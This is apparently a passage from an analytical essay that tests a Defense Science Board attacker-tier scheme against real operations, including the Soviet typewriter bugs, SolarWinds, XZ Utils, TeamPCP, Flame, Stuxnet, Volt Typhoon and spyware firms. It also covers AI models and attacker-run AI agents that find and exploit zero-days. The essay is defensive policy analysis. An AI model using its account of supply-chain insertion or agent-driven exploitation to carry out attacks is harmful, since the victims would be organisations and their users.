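The task force's main example is a set of sixteen altered IBM Selectric typewriters that reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US consulate in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the published edition of the history that the task force cited with the date 2009, recounts the operation using NSA records and interviews. GUNMAN was the NSA's name for its own search, but the task force also used it for the Soviet operation.

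A Selectric prints with a ball that has all the characters on its surface. When a typist presses a key, small metal arms move in a combination unique to that character and bring the right part of the ball to the paper. The Soviets replaced six of these arms with ones with a strong magnet in the tip. They hid sensors and a circuit in a metal bar that ran along the machine. The sensors picked up the magnets' movements, and the circuit turned each movement into a four-bit code, stored up to eight codes, and then sent them in a short radio burst to a nearby listening post.

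Four bits allow only sixteen codes, fewer than the letters of the alphabet, so some characters must have shared a code. NSA analysts used probability to work out how the Soviets had probably recovered the text. The implant also did not record spaces, backspaces or hyphens, because the ball did not move for them. The claim in the task force's summary that the implant transmitted every keystroke is therefore slightly overstated.

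According to Maneki, Soviet intelligence officers most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs held the typewriters. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed about half an hour per machine. Investigators found no sign that any American had helped.

American inspectors missed the bugs for about eight years. Much of their equipment dated from the 1950s and could not detect the bugs' short radio bursts. The Soviets could switch the implants off during an inspection, and the implants transmitted in the same frequency band as Soviet television stations. A technician examined the embassy's typewriters in 1978. The implants of that time ran on batteries, but he expected any bug to draw on the machine's power supply, so he X-rayed only the motor and nearby parts.

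The United States found out because of a tip-off in August 1983, when the NSA learned that a friendly government had discovered a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. That bug was not in a typewriter and worked quite differently, but NSA analysts reasoned that if the Soviets had gone to such lengths against a smaller Western ally, they had probably done the same to the United States. In February 1984, President Reagan approved a secret plan to replace the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment and bring the old machines home.

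The NSA gave its staff 100 days to make the exchange. They X-rayed the new equipment before it left so they could later check it for tampering, and closed the crates with staples that had microscopic markings. In Moscow, the Soviets turned off the embassy's lift for maintenance after the first day, so the staff had to carry most of the ten tons of equipment by hand. The embassy needed 250 new typewriters, but the NSA could find only 50, which went to the most sensitive offices.

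About 25 people searched the old machines in trailers at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters. They worked six days a week and compared X-rays of each item with X-rays of a standard one. Their chief offered $5,000 to whoever found a bug. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, so he X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits packed into the metal bar.

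His colleagues argued about it the next morning. Some Selectrics had memory, which could have explained the extra circuits, but a metal bar was a strange place to put it. They eventually found bugs in six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment. NSA-trained inspectors then found seven more in Moscow and three in Leningrad.

GUNMAN is good evidence that creating vulnerabilities can take years. The Soviets produced five versions of the implant, and the circuits included a type of memory that NSA engineers had never seen. Maneki gives no cost for the operation, but NSA analysts thought the components of the other government's bug required a massive, modern industrial base, which suggests that design and manufacture were the expensive steps. Insertion was cheap because the Soviets controlled the customs post. Probably only a state could have had both the factories and the access.

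### The substituted chip

The task force thought a modern version of GUNMAN was "very feasible". It illustrated this with a drawing of a modified *integrated circuit*, or chip. The working part of a chip is a small piece of silicon, called a *die*, inside a protective package. An attacker could replace the die with an altered one and leave the package looking the same.

The altered chip would work normally until something triggered it, such as a particular input or the aircraft reaching a certain location. It could then shut down the system, produce wrong results or leak information. The task force called its drawing "notional" and did not report that anyone had found such a chip in an American weapon.

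According to the Defense Science Board, an attacker could secretly put the altered chip into one system or add it to a larger batch during normal manufacturing abroad. To reach a single system, the attacker would have to know a lot about the target. Adding the chip to a batch requires less precision, but most of the altered chips would probably end up elsewhere. By 2017, the Department of Defense was buying less than 1% of all chips designed for a specific use, and an even smaller share of ordinary electronics. Each altered chip that ends up elsewhere also increases the chance that someone will discover the alteration.

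Testing is unlikely to reveal that the chip was altered, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose a chip adds two 32-bit numbers. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion, possible pairs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. If the altered chip gives a wrong answer for only one pair, testers will almost certainly miss it. A real processor is even harder to test because its output can also depend on earlier inputs.

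Accidental bugs have the same advantage, but ordinary use tends to expose them eventually. The designer of a planted flaw can pick a trigger that won't come up in testing or everyday use. In 2017, the Defense Science Board cited Volkswagen as a confirmed case of malicious insertion. The carmaker had added software that detected emissions tests and made the car run cleanly only during them. Volkswagen already had the access it needed because the cars were its own product.

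An inspector can also look for an altered chip by measuring its heat, timing or electromagnetic emissions, or by comparing an image of its interior with an earlier one. This resembles what the NSA did with the typewriters, and it requires a clean chip for comparison. If the attacker altered the original design, every copy will have the same flaw and none will look unusual.

A buyer can also use several chips from independent sources and accept the answer that most of them give. The system needs 2*t* + 1 chips to keep working when *t* are compromised, so it needs three to tolerate one bad chip and five to tolerate two. An attacker has to compromise a majority of the chips, but the defender has to pay for the extra ones. The method fails if the supposedly independent suppliers buy their dies from the same factory.

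An investigator who finds a planted flaw may mistake it for an accident. The Board's 2017 task force had seen incidents that may have been failed attempts to plant flaws in critical weapon systems, but it could not tell how widespread such activity was. Public evidence about military hardware is therefore limited, and later cases from outside the military are better evidence of what it takes to create a vulnerability.

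### Crypto AG and SolarWinds

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines, which scramble messages so that outsiders can't read them. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it for about $5.75 million. Over the years, it sold machines to more than a hundred governments. Many of them received machines whose encryption looked strong but which American codebreakers could break. The Germans left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the arrangement in 2020, drawing on an internal CIA history.

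The two agencies created a vulnerability and exploited it for decades, but they did not need to spend billions to plant it. Customers paid for the machines that exposed them, and the company even made a profit.

The agencies, however, needed the resources of a state more to use the flaw than to create it. They had to collect the scrambled messages, which customers sent all over the world. A rich criminal could perhaps have bought a small Swiss firm, but would have struggled to intercept the diplomatic traffic of a hundred governments.

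The attackers in the SolarWinds case worked through a supplier they did not own. SolarWinds is a Texas company that makes Orion, a program for managing large computer networks. By 2019, the attackers had broken into the company and begun to tamper with the process that turns its source code into a finished program. SolarWinds then unknowingly built Orion with a hidden way in, known as a *back door*, and signed the result as genuine. From March 2020, it sent this version to customers as an ordinary update.

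About 18,000 customers installed the SolarWinds update that contained the back door. The hackers followed up on only a small fraction of them, including nine US federal agencies and about a hundred companies. The security firm FireEye discovered the back door in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. In April 2021, the US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

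This was also a created vulnerability, since Orion did not contain the back door until the hackers put it there. The operation took more than a year. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, estimated that at least a thousand engineers had worked on it. Microsoft was among the victims, so Smith may have had a reason to estimate high, because missing a large attack is less embarrassing than missing a small one. Even if he was right, employing a thousand engineers for a year at $200,000 each would cost $200 million, well short of billions.

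It is less clear that only a state could have done it. The hackers worked over the internet, so they needed no access to a factory or customs post. A large criminal group might have managed the insertion, but it would probably have had more trouble picking out the few victims that mattered from thousands and spying on them unnoticed for months.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing data, and many versions of the Linux operating system include it. It's *open source*, which means anyone can read the code and propose changes. A volunteer had maintained it for years, largely alone.

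In 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began to make useful contributions, and other accounts pressed the volunteer to accept more help. Jia Tan gradually gained the authority to publish new versions. One published in February 2024 contained a back door that could have let its author take control of certain Linux machines over the internet.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door about five weeks later. He noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ Utils. By then, the back door had reached some test versions of Linux but few of the stable versions that most organisations use.

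Jia Tan spent more than two years creating the vulnerability, so the case supports the task force's claim about how much time this takes. It does not support the claim about money, because the visible work was part-time programming and correspondence that one person or a small team could have done. Many observers suspected a state because of the technical skill and patience involved, but neither proves that a government was responsible, and the evidence made public in 2024 did not show who was behind the name.

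The attack also shows that a half-second delay can be enough to expose a flaw that took years to plant. A state relying on one such flaw at the start of a war would have to consider that someone like Freund might find it first.

### A criminal case: TeamPCP

TeamPCP, a group that emerged in late 2025, is the clearest evidence that criminals can create vulnerabilities. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the group put malicious code into hundreds of open-source tools and extorted money from victims.

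The group stole developers' passwords and other credentials, or tricked developers into giving them away. It then used a developer's account to publish a malicious version of a tool. When other developers installed that version, the code stole their credentials too, which let the group tamper with the tools those developers maintained. The group automated part of this with Shai-Hulud, a *worm* (a program that spreads by itself).

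In March 2026, TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a program that connects users to more than a hundred AI language models. Krebs reports that the security firm CloudSEK found this attack alone had collected secrets from over 2,500 organisations. The group also tampered with Trivy, a tool developers use to look for vulnerabilities. Its users included the European Commission.

CERT-EU, which handles cyber security for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers got into the Commission through Trivy. Security Affairs' *European Commission breach exposed data of 30 EU entities, CERT-EU says* gives three reasons. The break-in coincided with the tampering, the intruders targeted cloud infrastructure and credentials for Amazon's cloud service, and the Commission had received the malicious version of Trivy through its normal updates. SolarWinds' customers had also let attackers in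 by installing routine updates.

In August 2026, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with fourteen offences between them. *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026) reported a police estimate that the malicious code might have compromised more than 1,000 organisations and allowed the theft of over half a million credentials. At the press conference, an officer put the victims' repair costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and alleged that the group had written the malware itself, according to the transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026).

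These are allegations, and the figures are early estimates. But the case against the "billions" premise doesn't depend on whether these two men are guilty, because somebody inserted the code, and investigators describe a criminal group that inserted it within months.

Investigators disagree about how organised the group was. The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* quotes a federal police statement calling it a "highly organised syndicate". Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, described it as a community of skilled individuals with one person at its centre. Both accounts describe something far short of a national programme with factories and spies.

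The group also made the method available to others. In May 2026, somebody published the code of the third version of Shai-Hulud. TeamPCP then offered $1,000 in virtual currency for the largest supply chain attack carried out with it, and scored entrants by how often people downloaded the tools they compromised. A contestant could therefore plant malicious code in a widely used product with a program someone else had written. By the task force's definitions, that combines the skill of Tier I with the method of Tier V.

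The task force's account of Tier V includes malicious software inserted during a product's life for later use, and the credentials TeamPCP stole did allow further break-ins later. A strict reader might still object that TeamPCP delivered malware and did not create a vulnerability, because its code began stealing credentials soon after installation, whereas the back door in XZ Utils would have stayed there until its author wanted to use it. TeamPCP was less patient, but that doesn't mean criminals are unable to create vulnerabilities.

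States use the same cheap method. *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea's Sapphire Sleet* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed four attacks on npm, a public library of software components, to a North Korean group. Those attacks also involved compromised maintainers' accounts.

### Does it take a rich state?

The task force wrote that attackers in Tiers V and VI "can" invest billions of dollars and years of time, which is true of some states whether or not they need to. But it also described the dollar figures on its pyramid as the investment required to operate at each tier. If creating a vulnerability in a commercial product is enough for Tier V, then TeamPCP shows that the stated requirement is wrong.

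The software cases also blur the difference between creating a flaw and finding one. To create a flaw in somebody else's product, an attacker usually has to find a weakness in the people or systems that produce it. TeamPCP used stolen passwords, the SolarWinds hackers first had to break into the company, and Jia Tan took advantage of an overworked volunteer. These attackers created the vulnerability that customers faced, but they did so through ordinary weaknesses at the supplier, which often take few resources to exploit.

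A defender of the task force can reply that it meant a much harder job, because its definition refers to systems that are "otherwise strongly protected". An open-source tool that accepts contributions from strangers is not such a system. A state that wants to disable a particular military aircraft, for example, must get the right part past the manufacturer's checks and into that aircraft. The part must then stay hidden for years and work when the state needs it.

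Suppose a planted flaw has a 1% chance of giving the attacker what he wants from any one victim. A criminal who reaches 2,500 organisations can expect about 25 successes and doesn't much care which. A state with a single target has a 99% chance of failure. It could improve its odds by recruiting insiders, testing the altered part on a copy of the aircraft and preparing several other attacks in case the first fails, which could plausibly cost billions.

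A company can replace a bad software package in an afternoon once it knows about the problem, but military electronics often stay unchanged for years. An altered chip may therefore be worth much more to a state than a malicious update, even if it costs far more to plant.

The reply is reasonable, and the Defense Science Board supported part of it in 2017 when it called malicious insertion costly and potentially risky. But the Board gave no cost figure, and its public report describes no confirmed case of a planted flaw in an American weapon. It is plausible that planting a flaw in guarded hardware requires billions of dollars, but nobody has shown this publicly.

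Military hardware is also not as separate from cheap software as the reply suggests. In 2013, the task force listed open-source components among the reasons modern systems were vulnerable. According to the Board's 2017 study, about 70% of the electronics in a weapon system are obsolete or out of production before the system enters service. The department may then have to buy spare parts from distributors, which makes it harder to trace who made them. Someone might get a bad part into a weapon cheaply this way, but would have difficulty controlling which weapon.

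The 2017 study pointed out that an attacker who obtains a weapon's design can look for existing flaws and avoid the cost of planting one. Exercises by all three military services had shown that this was feasible. The longer a weapon stays in use, the more time an attacker has to study it and find a flaw. This is a further problem for the ranking, because a Tier IV team with stolen designs might have the same effect on an aircraft as a Tier V state with an altered chip.

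The restriction to rich states makes most sense for attackers who can reliably plant flaws in well-guarded systems of their choice, not for everyone who can create a vulnerability. An official who hears of a planted flaw should ask how well protected the product was and whether the attacker could have chosen who received it.

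## Can real attackers be sorted into the tiers?

The task force assigned tiers to two common types of attack and three real operations. It put phishing in Tier I, spear-phishing in Tier II, both the Flame virus and the software behind the 2008 breach of classified US networks in Tier IV, and Project GUNMAN at the top. These ratings measure different things, and some well-known attackers are even harder to place.

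### Phishing and spear-phishing

The Defense Science Board used the sender's disguise both to separate phishing from spear-phishing and to grade spear-phishing attacks. In the most sophisticated attacks, the sender poses as a boss, co-worker or close friend, and in weaker ones as a looser connection, such as someone from a social network.

This scale measures deception, but the tiers are supposed to depend on the kind of flaw the attacker can use. A convincing e-mail from the "boss" may carry an exploit for an old flaw or a new one, or it may just ask for a password.

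In March 2011, attackers broke into the security company RSA with an e-mail about a recruitment plan. The disguise was ordinary, and an employee had to retrieve the message from a junk folder. But the attached spreadsheet exploited a flaw in Flash that its maker, Adobe, did not yet know about. The attack would be in Tier II according to the task force's example, but in Tier III or higher according to its definitions.

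### The software behind Operation Buckshot Yankee

Operation Buckshot Yankee was the Pentagon's response to the 2008 breach. The task force rated the "complexity and sophistication" of the software used in the breach as Tier IV, but did not say which flaw the software exploited.

Outside analysts identified the software as agent.btz, a worm that copied itself onto removable drives. It relied on AutoRun, a feature Microsoft had designed to let Windows start a program when someone plugged in a drive. On the public evidence, the attackers therefore did not need to discover a flaw. Judged only by the kind of flaw they used, they could have been in Tier II.

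The task force may have had classified reasons for its higher rating. William Lynn, who commissioned the study, had already written that a foreign intelligence agency put the code on the flash drive. A team from such an agency would fit Tier IV whatever flaw it used, but the rating would then be based on the attackers' identity.

### Was Flame's forged certificate a discovery?

Flame was a spying program found in May 2012 on computers in the Middle East. It could pass as a Windows update because it carried a forged certificate that seemed to come from Microsoft.

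Computers check an update by its digital signature. The signer signs a short "fingerprint" calculated from the file, and MD5 is an old method of calculating fingerprints. If an attacker can produce a harmless file and a malicious one with the same fingerprint, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. Flame's makers used this weakness in MD5 to attach a genuine Microsoft signature to a forged certificate.

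The weakness was publicly known, and Marc Stevens, a cryptanalyst at the Dutch research institute CWI, traced its history. Chinese researchers first produced matching MD5 fingerprints in 2004. Stevens and his colleagues made the attack more flexible in 2007 and used it in 2008 to forge a certificate authority, a body whose signature other computers trust. Microsoft and several governments then barred certificate authorities from using MD5 signatures from 15 January 2009. Stevens's group published its code that June, believing the problem was over.

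Microsoft had overlooked one of its licensing services, which still used MD5. Flame's makers apparently attacked it in February 2010. Stevens pointed out that any knowledgeable attacker could have done so with the published code, which makes the attack look like Tier II work.

But Flame's makers did not use the published code. Stevens found they had developed a different version of the attack, possibly before June 2009, and he judged that it required "world-class cryptanalysis". In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens also describe the attack as different from those in the public literature.

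The weakness in MD5 was public, but Flame's method of exploiting it was not, and neither was Microsoft's oversight. Flame's makers discovered that an important service still depended on MD5. They also developed their own exploit, which the definition of Tier IV mentions separately from discovering vulnerabilities. Tier IV therefore seems right, but the forged certificate is better evidence for it than the complexity of the software, which the task force gave as its reason.

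The task force put Flame in Tier IV, but Business Insider's *Defense Science Board Warns Of 'Existential Cyber Attack'* gave Flame and Stuxnet as examples of Tier V–VI attacks. It also described such attacks as requiring modified hardware, although Flame was software.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. A Belarusian security company found it in June 2010. The task force mentioned it to show how destructive cyber attacks can be, but did not use it as an example of any tier.

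Stuxnet spread through four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not fixed. One of them, in the software that manages printers, had been public since a security magazine described it in April 2009, but Microsoft had missed the article. The other three appear to have been new discoveries.

Once inside the plant, Stuxnet looked for a particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Writing it required knowledge of Windows, Siemens equipment and uranium enrichment, which suggests a large and well-funded team. By the same standard used for Flame, Stuxnet belongs in Tier IV.

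There is also a good case for placing the attackers behind Stuxnet in Tier VI. In June 2012, the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built the worm and tested it on real centrifuges. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry it in. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News in 2019 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer who helped with this. If these accounts are right, the operation combined software with spies and physical access to achieve a specific political outcome, which covers most of the elements of Tier VI. It does not establish the remaining element, scale, because a single operation does not show how many others the two states could run at the same time.

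As far as is publicly known, Stuxnet's makers did not plant a flaw in a Siemens or Microsoft product before Iran bought it, which is the method that defines Tier V. They exploited existing flaws and used human agents to reach them. An operation can therefore have the features of Tiers IV and VI without those of Tier V, which fits poorly with a scheme that ranks the three in order.

A Pentagon advisory committee may also have had reasons not to rate an attack that the press had attributed to the United States.

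### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state group that breaks into American infrastructure, including electricity, water and communications companies. Microsoft described it publicly in May 2023. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies warned that it had had access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war with the United States.

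Its methods were mostly simple. It often got in through known flaws in firewalls, routers and other equipment at the edge of a network, including an unpatched firewall. It then used stolen passwords and the administrative tools built into Windows. It hid its location by sending its traffic through home and office routers that their makers no longer supported.

An investigator who saw only one of these break-ins could reasonably put the group in Tier I or II. In August 2024, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen linked the group, with moderate confidence, to a zero-day in software that internet providers use to manage their networks. This would put the group in at least Tier III, although nothing suggests that its members had become more skilled. The task force placed China in the top two tiers, but a country's rating does not have to apply to every group that works for it.

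The tiers also leave out much of what Volt Typhoon does well. They rank attackers by the code they can write and the flaws they can find or create, but Volt Typhoon uses the victim's own tools and may hardly need to write any code. It is skilled at learning how a network works and behaving enough like the staff to stay there for years.

This also affects the defence. If a power company treated the intruders as Tier II, it might patch the firewall and close the case while the intruders still had valid passwords. The task force's advice for defending against Tiers III and IV, which is to limit the damage after a break-in, would serve the company better.

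### Companies that sell unknown flaws

Spyware companies look for unknown flaws in phones and browsers and sell tools that exploit them. The best known is NSO Group, an Israeli company whose Pegasus program can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone. In 2021, Google's researchers studied an NSO exploit that worked without the victim touching anything and called it one of the most technically sophisticated they had seen.

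Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025 and attributed 42 to some type of attacker. According to SecurityWeek, it linked 15 to spyware companies and three more to likely ones, the first time these companies had accounted for the most. State espionage groups accounted for 12 and probably three more. The Record reported that Google linked another nine to hackers who wanted money. Google's Clement Lecigne told The Record that most of the spyware companies "primarily sell to nation-states".

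A spyware company has the skill and organisation of Tier IV, but that tier covers only criminals and states. Its customers are harder to place. Suppose a small country's interior ministry has no hackers of its own and buys access to the phone of the navigation contractor's chief engineer. The ministry relies on others for the code, the delivery and much of the plan, as a Tier I attacker does. But unlike a typical Tier I attacker, it is a government and uses a flaw that has no patch.

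A government can buy spyware fairly cheaply, even if it employs no one who has ever found a software flaw. In 2016, the New York Times reported that NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones.

The task force recognised that weak attackers sometimes have strong tools, but neither of its two explanations covers a state that uses a private company's spyware. The first is that low-tier attackers use sophisticated techniques that others have "developed and exposed", but a spyware company keeps its exploits secret. The second is that states lend their abilities to outside groups, but here the company lends its abilities to the state.

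An analyst could treat the company and the ministry as a single Tier IV attacker. This makes sense from the engineer's point of view, because the phone is equally exposed no matter who found the flaw. But the ministry would then drop back to Tier I the day its contract ended, even though its staff had not changed.

### What an investigator can tell from a break-in

The tiers describe attackers' capabilities, but an investigator sees only what an attacker did, and a capable attacker may use the simplest method that works.

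An intruder's method may reveal little about who the intruder is. Suppose the contractor suffers 100 break-ins, 90 by ordinary criminals and ten by a foreign state. The criminals always use known flaws, and the state does so nine times out of ten. Investigators will then see 99 break-ins through known flaws, nine of them by the state. Learning that an intruder used a known flaw therefore lowers the chance that the state was responsible only slightly, from 10% to about 9%.

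In the example, the use of an unknown flaw would be much stronger evidence, because only the state uses such flaws. In reality, spyware companies sell them to customers who could not find them on their own. Even a sophisticated attack therefore does not prove that the attacker has the skill it required, because someone else may have supplied the means.

Other clues can help identify an attacker or its purpose, and an analyst can then estimate the attacker's capability from what else is known about it. Stuxnet's code was evidence that its developers knew a particular Iranian plant in detail, and Volt Typhoon spent years inside companies that had little information a spy would want. The type of product attacked can also narrow the list of suspects. Google found that just over half of the zero-days it attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 involved security appliances and equipment at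 the edge of networks, while spyware companies preferred phones and browsers.

The tiers are more useful for planning than for investigation, because an official choosing protection for a radar does not have to identify the attacker. After a break-in, an investigator can usually give only a range, such as "at least Tier II and possibly much higher", and even the lower limit is wrong if the attacker used someone else's tools.

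### Finding unknown flaws with AI

The division between Tiers II and III is based on the assumption that discovering a new vulnerability takes unusual expertise. By late 2026, AI models were doing much of this work.

The best results came from companies that build the models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber helped find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). In laboratory tests, an unreleased Anthropic model built five working sequences of exploits against major platforms, including Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) reported that the flaws now have patches.

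People with no training can find easier flaws at almost no cost. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026), Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on for WordPress, the website software, and the add-on had more than 40,000 active installations. Outside reviewers confirmed the flaw within 24 hours. Otto chose the target carefully, avoiding both abandoned programs and Linux, which thousands of researchers already study. The result therefore does not show that a novice could find a flaw in Firefox, though an attacker would not need one to break into many small websites.

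AI also helps with Tier II work. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. Each exploit let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The word "reproduced" suggests that the flaws were already known. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per working exploit, within the $40 to $4,000 that the task force quoted for ready-made attack kits.

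### Attackers who use AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers' growing use of AI. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* summarises the main finding, which is that Google had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker, a criminal, planned to use the exploit against many victims, but Google may have prevented this by finding it early.

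The clearest case came in September, when suspected Chinese hackers used AI agents against universities in East Asia. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) recounts Amazon's investigation. The operator chose the targets and asked for access, and the agents worked out how to get it. They found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical scans, and used it to take full control of a university server. They went from studying the program's interface to first exploiting the flaw in about 11 minutes.

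IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) reported that Amazon had high confidence that the flaw was new, because it found no earlier fix, advisory or database entry. Amazon had only moderate confidence in the link to China and did not establish that a government was involved.

The 11 minutes make the agents look more capable than they were. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes one attempt in which the agents took 148 actions over 16 hours and failed. In another, they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of credentials and also failed. The program they did break into was an easier target because it requires a login only if its owner turns that setting on.

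The operator is hard to place in a tier. Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw is Tier III work, but the operator had left the agents' control panel on the internet without a password, which let Amazon read the instructions. Either a skilled team or someone who knows little more than what to ask the agents to do could make that mistake.

The aftermath also shows a problem with the category of known vulnerabilities, because a flaw can become known before there is an update to fix it. The maintainers of MONAI Label added a correction to their public source code on 19 October, where anyone could study it and work out what it repaired, but a month later there was still no corrected version to install. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 24 November the US government had told its agencies to patch the flaw. Owners could turn on the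 login or cut the server off from the internet, but they could not install an update, which is the usual defence against Tier II.

### How many attackers have crossed the line?

The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly than the number that people find. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. The task force cited nearly 5,000 new vulnerabilities for all of 2011.

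Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as reported in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The monthly average rose from about 10.6 to 17.6. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, accounting for roughly three of the seven extra vulnerabilities each month. Google's researchers suggested that most of the growth came from known flaws, possibly because attackers were using AI to study patches and public descriptions.

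*Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI system designed to analyse patches and produce exploits from them. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state and criminal groups were adopting systems in which several AI agents work together. The Board had warned of this race between attackers and administrators in 2007, and AI gives administrators even less time to apply patches.

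A sceptic can point to a study by the security company VulnCheck, which identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI and confirmed attacks on only 14 of them. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the study, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", according to The Next Web. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from its Project Glasswing, but only 126 had led to published entries in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities.

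The study is good evidence that attackers had not rushed to use the flaws that defenders found with AI. It is weaker evidence about the line between Tiers II and III, because an attacker who discovers a flaw with AI has no reason to report it. It also covers only the first half of 2026, before the attack on the universities.

AI has not changed why the distinction between published and unpublished flaws matters. As in 2013, defenders cannot install a patch that does not exist. Evidence up to November 2026 suggests that more people can now exploit unpublished flaws, but the number of zero-days exploited each month has risen only from eight to 11, and AI may not be responsible for all of that increase.

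Whether these people belong in Tier III depends on whether an analyst counts the AI's expertise as theirs. The task force's Tier I covers attackers who depend on other people's code and plans. By that rule, Otto would stay in Tier I despite finding a new flaw, because the models supplied most of the expertise. But a defender who relied on that rating would wrongly expect patching to be enough. For planning, it makes more sense to rate the person and the AI together, as with the ministry and the spyware company. That rating may change whenever a better model comes out.

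AI may blur the line between Tiers III and IV more, because the task force drew it by team size and organisation. One operator with several AI agents can now try many approaches at once and keep them running overnight. OpenAI's 948 exploits in 30 hours are the kind of output the task force would have expected from a large, well-funded group. Money still matters, since $1.2 million is a lot for a lone thief, but the thief no longer has to recruit and manage dozens of specialists.

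Investigators will also find it harder to infer an attacker's skill from the use of an unknown flaw. Suppose AI lets the criminals in the earlier example use an unknown flaw in nine of their 90 break-ins, while the state still does so in one of its ten. The contractor would then see ten break-ins through unknown flaws, only one of them by the state. The chance that the state was behind any given one of these would be 10%, the same as before investigators considered the method.

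## What defence did the report propose when the strongest attackers cannot be kept out?

The task force did not believe the Department of Defense could keep Tier V and VI attackers out of its systems. It proposed protecting a small part of the armed forces to a very high standard and the rest to a lower one. It hoped the threat of retaliation would discourage the attacks these defences could not stop.

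### Why the task force gave up on a complete defence

The Defense Science Board started from the three parts of risk: threat, vulnerability and consequence. It said that no credible method could reduce any of them to zero, alone or together with the others.

Threats would continue because the armed forces' growing dependence on computers attracted enemies. Vulnerabilities would continue because decades of work had removed only some of the inherent flaws, and the department had "barely begun" to deal with the ones an enemy might plant. The task force wrote less about consequences, which it divided into fixable and fatal, but a military that depends on its networks cannot eliminate the harm when they fail.

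Testing cannot prove that a system is secure. The task force considered it extremely difficult, and therefore prohibitively expensive, to search for planted flaws such as the altered chip in the contractor's navigation unit.

The defender also has to guard every part of a system, because the attacker can concentrate on the weakest. The task force concluded that protecting all military systems from the most advanced attackers was "neither feasible nor affordable", and that a defence-only strategy had failed.

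The case against defending fully against the top tiers depends mainly on the premise about detection, because a defender cannot repair a flaw that nobody can find. The impossibility of zero risk applies to Tier I as much as to Tier VI, so it is a reason to settle for "good enough", as the task force advised, but not a reason to treat the top tiers differently. The task force compared the problem to German submarines in the Second World War and to the safety of air travel, where people contained a danger without eliminating it.

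The task force wrote in its findings that present technology did not allow a confident defence against the most sophisticated attacks, but in the chapter on deterrence it called defence against a Tier V–VI attack impossible. The evidence supports the first, more cautious claim, which leaves room for better ways to inspect chips and software. To justify the second, the task force would have had to rule out future methods as well, and it did not try to.

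### What the red teams' success proves

According to the report, the Defense Department's own red teams had "a nearly perfect success rate" at breaking into its systems with downloadable tools. The task force argued that if a few smart people could do so much damage in a few days, a determined enemy with money and time could do far more.

The red teams broke in with free tools, so it is fair to infer that a foreign intelligence service could also have broken into the networks of 2012. But their success is weak evidence that no network can be defended, because they attacked badly maintained networks and didn't test how a well-maintained one would hold up.

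According to the Defense Science Board, most successful attacks on Defense Department networks resulted from personnel failures or out-of-date software in firewalls and detection systems, and patching could have prevented most of them. The task force heard about one person who gave a red team access through the same known vulnerability two years in a row. In the second year, this person complained to the testers about the previous year's lapse.

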